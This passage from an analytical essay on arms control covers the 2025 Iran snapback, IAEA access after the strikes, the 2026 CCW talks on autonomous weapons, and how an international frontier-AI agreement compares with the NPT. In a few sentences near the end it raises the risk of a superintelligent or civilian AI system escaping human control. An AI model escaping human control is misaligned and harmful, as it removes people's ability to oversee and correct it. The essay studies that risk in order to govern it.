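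Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, and in August 2025 they triggered the clause because Iran had been exceeding its limits since 2019. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, nine against and two abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a Western veto. Without the clause, reimposing sanctions would have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

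A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months for more diplomacy, and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September. Britain's representative said that all UN members had to comply, while Russia's said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Russia held that Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October, ending the remaining restrictions. Iran's mission in Vienna still called the restored sanctions baseless a year later, in a note published by Mehr News Agency, and pointed out that some permanent members agreed.

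So the clause solved the voting problem but could not make Russia and China apply sanctions they regard as void. That is a serious weakness, because the restored resolutions restrict arms sales to Iran, and Russia and China are the most likely sellers. Both also sit on the committee that supervises the sanctions, which works by consensus. Even so, the clause gives governments that want to enforce the sanctions a legal basis they would otherwise lack.

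### Uranium that inspectors cannot find

On 12 June 2025, before Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain the uranium traces at undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained. The Board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb, and its findings do not legally authorise the use of force. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards, both without Security Council authorisation.

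The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, and inspectors lost most of their knowledge of the nuclear programme. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kg of it is still at one site but has not been able to check. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards new inspections. Iran says European pressure for sanctions and a critical Board resolution that November ended the agreement.

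A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli forces again hit nuclear sites. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so few observers expect the Council to act.

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have not seen any other facility since. The IAEA wrote in a report of 13 November that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper, reports that a deputy foreign minister has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and Iran's other conditions are met. In late November Iran's nuclear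 chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

Iran also argues that it cannot give inspectors safe access to bombed buildings. This is plausible for a collapsed tunnel, but it does not explain why Iran has not provided an updated account of its uranium.

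The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants. But inspectors can no longer say how much of its declared near-weapons-grade uranium Iran still has or where it is, as they could in early June 2025. That stock alone would be enough for a small hidden enrichment plant to make material for several bombs. Whether the attacks made an Iranian bomb less likely therefore depends on how much of the stock Iran can still reach, which outsiders do not know.

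### Leaving, or staying and refusing

Iranian legislators introduced a bill to leave the NPT in March 2026, during the second war. In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the parliament's national security committee, said, "The NPT has brought us no benefit." He argued that it had not protected Iran from attacks by nuclear-armed states. A bill would need approval from the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation, but the supreme leader makes the real decision. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, the committee's chairman said on 23 November that parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided on it.

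Iran's leadership has not decided to leave the treaty. Khatiri (2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*) finds that support for withdrawal is spreading well beyond the hardliners who have long wanted it. But he also quotes Ali Jannati, a former minister, who warned that even talking about leaving would bring another war. On 1 November the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran remained a member and upheld its commitments. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reports that neither Russia nor China supports an exit.

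For now, Iran may gain little by leaving the NPT, because it can get much of the practical benefit of withdrawal while remaining a member. A state's full safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its NPT membership, so withdrawal would end the IAEA's legal right to inspect. But Iran is already keeping inspectors out of every important site. Giving formal notice would signal publicly that Iran might want a bomb, and would give Israel and the United States three months to respond.

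Governments have tried to deter withdrawal without amending Article X. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. Suppliers can also write contracts that require a departing state to return equipment or keep it under inspection. The Council's promise only guarantees a discussion, because a permanent member can veto any penalty. A supplier can enforce its contract without a Council vote, but it cannot easily recover a reactor from a government that refuses to give it up.

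### Why a government may hide what it knows

American intelligence agencies have often learned of secret nuclear programmes before the IAEA did, and Washington has not always told anyone. *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, a 2018 article by Carnegie and Carson in *International Organization*, offers a formal explanation of this silence that does not rely on favouritism.

The model has three players: a state that may violate the rules, an enforcer that can detect the violation, and a third state that may arm in response. The enforcer can publicise the violation and threaten sanctions, or hide the evidence at a loss to itself. If it publicises the violation, the violator decides whether to stop, and the third state then decides whether to arm.

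For example, suppose the enforcer values the outcome at 10 if both states end up complying, 5 if only one does and 0 if neither does, and hiding the evidence lowers its payoff by 1. In the first three rows of this table, the third state stays unarmed if it hears nothing.

| What would happen after publicity | Enforcer's payoff from publicity | Enforcer's payoff from hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
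| The violator stops, and the third state stays unarmed | 10 | 4 | Publicity |
| The violator continues, but the third state never arms | 5 | 4 | Publicity |
| The violator continues, and the third state arms in response | 0 | 4 | Hiding |
| The violator continues, and the third state would arm in any case | 0 | −1 | Publicity |

The enforcer hides the violation only if it cannot stop the violator and another state would copy the violation. Saudi Arabia is a plausible example, since its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

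Hiding a violation also works only if the third state remains unsure whether one occurred. Suppose that arming would leave the third state 3 worse off if the suspected violator is innocent and 3 better off if it is guilty. The third state then stays unarmed as long as it thinks guilt is less than 50 per cent likely. If arming against a guilty rival would instead leave it 6 better off, the threshold falls to one in three. In a version of the model where everyone knows everyone else's motives, the enforcer never hides anything, because the third state can work out that a violation has occurred. Similarly, if an enforcer had a reputation for hiding violations, other states would not be reassured by its silence.

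Carnegie and Carson contrast this enforcer with a neutral monitor such as the IAEA, which cannot hide what it finds. It is therefore more believable when it reports nothing wrong, but states that want honest inspections have to accept the risk that it will publicise a violation nobody can stop and others will copy.

The theory fits American policy towards Israel fairly well. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a nuclear weapon, and the United States stopped pressing it to give up its programme. An announcement would have put Arab governments under pressure to respond. But the United States may also have kept quiet because Israel was a friend. In the 1980s it played down its knowledge of Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A government may stay silent to protect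 either the treaty or a partner, so we cannot tell from its silence alone which explanation is right.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions mainly deter states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions have a poor reputation because North Korea built its weapons under them and Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent while under severe American sanctions. On Miller's argument, such cases are misleading because they leave out the states that were deterred.

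In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that cut off American aid and nuclear exports to countries that sought the means to make bomb material without full inspections. A government that depended on the United States could see what it would lose by starting a weapons programme. Miller found that such states became much less likely to start one after the threat became credible. The states that still went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, such as North Korea and Iran after its 1979 revolution, so the United States ended up sanctioning the states least likely to give in.

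Suppose twenty states are tempted to build a bomb and fifteen of them depend on the United States (the numbers are invented). The threat of sanctions deters fourteen of those fifteen. The fifteenth misjudges the threat, starts a programme and abandons it under sanctions. The five states that don't depend on the United States start programmes and continue despite sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions would find one success in six cases, although the sanctions policy had changed the behaviour of fifteen of the twenty states.

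The argument is a convincing criticism of studies that count only imposed sanctions, but the number of states the threat deterred is harder to establish. States that depend on American trade and aid often have American protection too, and so may not want a bomb. Miller's comparison over time partly addresses this, because many of those alliances were older than the laws. But in the same years the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting sales of sensitive technology and the NPT was gaining members, so some of the change may be due to them.

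If Miller is right, the threat of sanctions is only as strong as the target's dependence on the country making it. North Korea trades mainly with China and has been selling weapons to Russia, and Iran sells most of its oil to China. In Verdier's model, having another patron reduces the sanction an outsider expects. American sanctions could therefore deter less even if Congress never changed the law.

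### Enforcement by a few

No one has seriously proposed requiring all the NPT's parties to agree before anyone punishes a violator. The accused state could veto its own punishment, and this spring's review conference could not agree on a single sentence about Iran. Spreading the cost of enforcement across 190 states would also give each a reason to leave the work to others. The United States can impose sanctions on its own, and it gains enough from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to bear much of the cost.

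A few powerful states enforce the rules when it suits them. Critics most often cite the cases of Israel and India. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel did not, and suffered no penalty. In 1998 the Council condemned the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan without imposing sanctions. The United States imposed its own, lifted most of them within about three years, and later led the campaign for India's 2008 exemption from the nuclear export rules.

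Defenders of this record reply that Israel and India never joined the NPT and so broke no promise under it, whereas Iran and North Korea accepted inspections and then deceived the inspectors. This is legally correct, but it also means that a state that joins the treaty and cheats can face harsher treatment than one that refuses to join and openly builds a bomb.

The reply also does not address unequal treatment among members. When South Korea disclosed its secret enrichment and plutonium experiments in 2004, the Board expressed serious concern but did not find it in non-compliance or report it to the Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance the following year. There were good reasons to treat the two differently, because South Korea's experiments were tiny and it cooperated with the inspectors. But several of the governments that judged those reasons sufficient were South Korea's friends.

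The five permanent members of the Security Council are the safest from punishment, because each can veto any penalty against itself. The Council could not punish one of them for giving a bomb to an ally or refusing to negotiate on disarmament. Most non-nuclear-weapon states knew this when they joined the treaty, but they could not have known how the enforcers would treat a member whose plants were under inspection. Israel, which has never accepted full inspections itself, has twice joined the United States in bombing such plants in Iran. Iranian advocates of withdrawal cite those attacks more than any failure by the nuclear-weapon states to disarm, although no other member has announced that it will leave because of the attacks.

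## Autonomous weapons: the consensus rule applied to military AI

Only one consensus body has tried to write rules for weapons that may use AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but Russia and the United States did not. The conference settled for two more years of work, which may or may not produce a treaty.

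An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous if its pilot chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI. For example, some warships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles by themselves, using radar and fixed rules.

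The 1980 CCW is a framework for separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties adopt new protocols by consensus. A protocol takes effect once 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that do. Russia could therefore let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and avoid any new legal duty by not joining it. By objecting, it stops the other 127 parties from using the convention to bind themselves.

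### The talks up to September 2026

The talks produced little for most of their history. A group of government experts took over from informal meetings in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty at the 2021 review conference, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). *Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) names those three and Israel as the states that most often blocked proposals to negotiate one. In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to draw up "elements of an instrument" by consensus, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

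The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings. They agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which they had long failed to reach, and on the need for human judgement and control to keep the use of these weapons within the laws of war. The following week, governments gave their views at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. The Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements a "monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final text omitted references to reliability, predictability and traceability that every earlier version had contained.

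RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Underdal's law of the least ambitious program would predict this. Panama and Mexico, which wanted a stronger text, said at the preparatory meeting that the group had left out important elements to reach consensus.

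### What governments wanted in November

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch treaty negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

The United States had circulated a different plan on 4 November, under which the experts would spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, the United States argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. It also argues that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that such rules avoid creating separate legal regimes for the states that ratify a treaty. The five-year timetable weakens the argument about speed,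 and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The American argument is stronger for later revisions, because governments can change a non-binding text without waiting for parliaments to ratify it.

Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. According to the Reuters report *Países vão negociar regulamentação de robôs assassinos até 2028* (Farge, 2026), Israel, Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, while around 100 countries favoured them.

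China's position is less clear. In September it supported developing more rules within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to all. The Guardian later counted it among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's article *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. China risked little by being open to a protocol while Russia was certain to object. In earlier papers, China had also defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly, as those that nobody could stop after launch and that would learn in unexpected ways.

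Press reports conflict most over Britain, France and Germany. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states supported or were open to a protocol, but lists these three among the opponents of binding law. Citing the American broadcaster NPR, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

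The three governments' own statements in September suggest that their positions differed. France said it could support a mandate to negotiate an instrument, but would work towards one that everybody could accept. In November it promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, according to *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not mention binding rules, so its position was probably the furthest of the three from that of the seven sponsors.

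### Five days of procedure

Russia used up much of the five-day conference on procedure. On the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, such as campaign groups and the European Union, speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, but under the consensus rule one objection was enough, and the session adjourned. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and delegations carried on informally. Head Topics says that on the Thursday Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. On the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because several states outside the convention had been shut out of the talks.

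Russia had tried this before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an annual meeting held entirely in informal mode because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers.

Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately stalled and did not act in good faith, while the American delegation looked for a text that everyone could accept. The two governments held similar views on binding rules but used the consensus rule differently. The United States used it to obtain weaker wording, while Russia also used it to reduce the time for discussing any wording, and so avoided having to defend a position on the weapons themselves. The disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were applying the existing protocols.

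### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Delegates reached agreement after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Over the next two years, the expert group will develop an instrument covering how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the group's mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. The wording may matter less than campaigners fear, because UN bodies often use "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty, and the 2023 mandate had covered only the elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that binding rules were still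 possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

The group must still work by consensus, which is a bigger obstacle. Any party can object to the text or its legal form. If the experts fail to agree in 2028, nothing changes, which suits a government that sees no need for new rules. Under the snapback clause in the Iran deal, by contrast, a failure to agree restored the sanctions. States that object here face no similar pressure.

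Unlike a body bound by consensus, the UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions over objections. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. According to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews, 163 states supported it. In December 2024 the full Assembly had adopted an earlier resolution, which only arranged a meeting in New York, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

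The 163 votes do not mean that 163 governments are ready to sign a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. Only around 100 states asked for binding rules in Geneva. The Assembly also has 193 members, so some of the 163 do not belong to the convention.

### How two earlier treaties left the forum

Governments have twice given up on the CCW and written a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a treaty. Delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, and withdrew from the talks when it got neither. In December, 122 states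 signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999 after 40 had ratified it.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. When the CCW's parties could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway started separate talks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) identifies four ways these talks differed from the CCW. Participants committed to a goal before they began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included campaign groups. In May 2008, 15 months after the first meeting, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin.

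The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. The CCW's parties tried again in 2011 with a weaker protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States and other large owners supported it. About 50 states, most of which had joined or signed the 2008 treaty, rejected it because they thought it would legitimise newer munitions. Consensus therefore let supporters of a strict ban block a partial limit that the main owners were willing to accept, and those owners still have no treaty limits specific to cluster munitions.

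### What war did to the two bans

Both treaties lost members after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, links the withdrawals to Russian threats. Lithuania had already left the cluster-munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Ukraine, a party to the landmine treaty, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal.

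Russia had never belonged to either treaty, so its absence alone does not explain the departures. Its neighbours had come to see it as more dangerous. In Verdier's terms, the rivalry z rose for five states whose rival had promised nothing, and the treaty offered them no compensation. Around 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, and most of them have no such neighbour.

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. None of the three had joined the treaty banning them, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether it restrains its members. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, which changed what they could do in a war. But the selection problem in the NPT statistics applies here too, because the governments that joined first were often those with the least use for mines.

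### A treaty without the main developers

Wan and colleagues want the governments most concerned about autonomous weapons to repeat the cluster-munitions process. They accept that a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but argue that standards spread and that the 2008 treaty made using cluster munitions more damaging to a user's reputation. The General Assembly could also open negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Under either route, one state could no longer block the others. The participating states could then agree on what control a human operator must have and which weapons they will not sell. Export rules could matter a good deal, since the UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire autonomous weapons that target people.

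Some governments that want rules still oppose moving the talks to another forum. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa supported a negotiating mandate but warned that changing the forum could deepen divisions.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than landmines. An inspector can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but a software update might make a piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms-control agreements since 1817 had no oversight, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could easily have none either. Armies also increasingly rely on autonomy, whereas many of the first members of the landmine treaty had little need for mines. A state that gives up autonomous weapons while its rival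 keeps them may soon want to withdraw, as Estonia and Finland did from the landmine treaty.

Ukraine supported or was willing to accept a protocol in Geneva while fighting Russia, but the protocol was being discussed inside a convention to which Russia belongs. Ukraine is therefore not a clear counterexample, because its position does not show whether it would bind itself under a treaty that Russia had refused to join.

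A separate treaty to protect civilians from indiscriminate or uncontrollable weapons can do some good without Russia or the United States, since each additional member helps, but one meant to stop an arms race between the United States and China needs both countries. The proposals in Geneva mainly concern compliance with the laws of war, so the case for going ahead without the objectors is stronger than it would be if the aim were to limit the number of weapons.

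Supporters could also wait until 2028 and use the threat of leaving to get better terms. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India said states must avoid a parallel set of rules, so neither would welcome a separate treaty. But the threat is weaker than the one that helped make the NPT permanent in 1995, because a state outside a new treaty would keep its weapons and lose its influence over the text, a loss the United States accepted in 1997.

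A separate treaty would stay open to late joiners, as the NPT did for France and China, but those two could keep their nuclear arsenals when they joined. The landmine treaty requires its members to give up their anti-personnel mines, and the United States, Russia and China still have not joined it nearly thirty years after its adoption.

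## How the stakes in an AI agreement compare with the nuclear case

Proposals for an agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, differ in much the same way as the NPT and the landmine treaty. Some would stop frontier AI from spreading while the leading countries keep developing it, and others would require those countries to limit themselves.

### Who would bear the burden

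An agreement to prevent the spread of advanced AI would work much as the NPT does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that members stop exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international inspectorate has not found compliant. An agreement that limits all parties is closer to the 1946 plan, or to the treaties that cut the American and Soviet arsenals. Under the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), every party, including those leading in AI, would forgo AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work.

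| | If the leaders continue and others hold back | If the leaders limit themselves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps its lead, but loses some chip sales and the freedom to release its best models openly | Gives up its lead and some of the growth it expects from AI |
| China | Keeps its programme if it counts as a leader; otherwise accepts second place | Gives up the chance to overtake, but has less reason to fear an American breakthrough |
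| Chip-making states | Lose customers outside the agreement | Lose orders from their largest customers |
| Middle powers with AI companies | Give up the option of their own frontier model | Give up little at once, and gain time to catch up |
| States with little AI industry | Give up an option few could afford, and depend on others for access | Give up nothing they are building, but wait longer for the benefits |

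In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an internationally agreed halt with an American national project that races ahead and tries to control AI development everywhere else. They rate the halt as low-risk for misuse, war and loss of human control, and the national project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for the other two. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, but the difference makes sense, because stopping the spread of AI can keep it from terrorists without making the leading developers more careful.

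A mutual limit on AI may also have less room for failure than the NPT, which has survived even though four states have nuclear weapons besides the five it recognises. If a single superintelligent system could escape human control and do worldwide harm, one hold-out able to build it could defeat the agreement.

The comparison depends heavily on whether China counts as a leader. The 1968 NPT let both superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, but American export controls on advanced chips already treat China as a state to be held back. A treaty built on those controls would resemble an NPT that counted the Soviet Union as a non-nuclear-weapon state. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, similarly concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks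 in one country's advantage.

### What a state gains, and what building costs

In Verdier's model of the NPT, a state joins if the payment it is offered (a) is at least as large as its gain from having nuclear weapons when its rival does not (z), minus the cost of building them (c) and the sanction for staying out (d).

A state gets most of the gain from nuclear weapons with its first bomb, because even a crude one changes how other states treat it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American defence scholars, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the value of AI instead rises gradually with performance. An AI treaty therefore has no dividing line as obvious as a first nuclear test.

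Gradual value makes small trades possible. Two governments could each accept a slightly lower ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, then see what the other did. In 1946 the United States had too few bombs to give them up gradually. But Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first. A government that believed this would assign a very large value to z and hesitate to accept even a small delay.

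Most states cannot afford to build frontier AI. One of the largest data centres now planned would use about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. An agreement against the spread of AI that covered only frontier systems would prohibit most governments from doing something they could not do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure the agreement would be shallow, and high compliance would be little evidence that it had changed what states did.

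Catching up with the leaders is much easier in AI than it was with the atomic bomb. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, whereas the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. An anti-spread agreement would have to prevent the release of downloadable models as well as the building of new ones. Under a mutual limit, the United States would give up, among other things, much of its lead over China.

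### Chips as the new uranium

Exporters of AI chips seem better able to withhold supplies than the nuclear exporters of the 1950s, whom India played off against each other. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production but relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75 per cent of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, although its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

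Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless argue that, while nuclear technology depends on scarce materials, AI has no input that exporters can reliably withhold. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and expect that Chinese companies could eventually make comparable chips. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

That contrast is overstated. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce mainly because they are hard to make, and Pakistan and North Korea learned to make them. Chip controls can cause delays, as nuclear export rules did. The more important difference is that a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, so no exporter can take it back once its owner releases it.

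Sanctions on China would also hurt the countries that imposed them. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need, and in 2025 it restricted their export. Few of the states that stayed out of the NPT could retaliate in that way.

### What inspectors could see

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because of its size and demand for power, but establishing what its chips are computing is much harder than finding it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that states accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power station revealed little about their armed forces. Inspecting an AI model might expose its algorithms, its training data and how a government uses it. They conclude that AI lies in a "dead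 zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too many military and commercial secrets.

They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This could make later limits on weapons easier to check. It would do little about a civilian system that escaped control. Carl Robichaud pointed out in Asterisk that this risk worries many safety researchers just as much.

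Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, which Hatz cites, he argues that the difficulties could become manageable if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Counting chips could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but it would not show whether a declared one was following the rules.

A ceiling on computing power would also weaken with time. If better methods every year halved the number of chips needed to train a given model, a cheat would need one eighth as many after three years and about one thirtieth after five. The IAEA does not have this problem with uranium, because the amount needed for a bomb changes little. AI inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, or governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling.

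Parties to an AI agreement might have little time to respond to a breach. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. In the nuclear case, Baruch considered even a year's warning too short for a Security Council debate.

The penalties for breaking an AI agreement are also uncertain. Finke assumes that, unless governments can switch off each other's chips, the great powers would keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Under the NPT, two superpowers could coerce smaller states, whereas the states most able to break a mutual limit on AI would also be responsible for enforcing it.

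### The price of giving up a useful technology

A state that renounces nuclear weapons can keep its power stations, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy in any case. Renouncing frontier AI would mean giving up commercial products along with weapons, because the same model might help to design a drug or plan an attack. If we call this civilian value v, a state joins only if

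a ≥ z + v − c − d

In the ten-state example used for the NPT, five states joined unpaid and payments totalling 6 brought in three more. If frontier AI has an extra civilian value of 2 for every state, only three join unpaid, and bringing in the other five of those eight costs 15. A buyer that values each renunciation at 3.5 would stop at six members.

The leaders could return much of this value cheaply by letting other states use their models. If access were worth the full 2 to each member, the compensation owed would fall back to 6. Article IV of the NPT similarly offered help with nuclear energy. Hatz describes a proposal by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues, called "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set rules on its use and share its benefits.

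A government will value access to foreign AI less if it fears losing that access in a dispute. If its hospitals or army depend on a foreign company's model, that company's government gains a new form of leverage over it. Sharing access also solves the problem only for an agreement to stop advanced AI from spreading to more countries. Under an agreement that limits every country, the leading countries would not have more advanced systems to share. Everyone would keep today's AI and forgo the same future benefits.

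AI's civilian value adds more to what a government gives up by joining an agreement than to what it could gain by cheating in secret. A government could use a hidden model for research or intelligence, but it could not openly sell a product it had promised not to build.

### When companies own the technology

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them. Private companies lead in AI, and *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that the American military now relies far more on civilian innovation than it did in the Cold War. Those companies can lobby against limits, and many profit from making their models widely available. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control advanced AI developed by an American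 company. If so, they might also doubt an American promise to stop that company.

Governments that join a treaty can pass laws to bind their companies, so private ownership is not a legal obstacle. Inspectors have visited private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Vaynman and Volpe add that companies have voluntarily joined restrictive arrangements to charge higher prices, avoid being shut out of valuable markets and get government help with compliance costs.

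These incentives give companies more reason to accept common standards than a ceiling. A company may welcome a certificate that helps it sell to governments, but a limit on its best model would reduce the income its investors expect. The obstacle to a ceiling is therefore political, and it is likely to be greatest in the United States, where the leading companies have the most to lose.

### Disagreement about the danger

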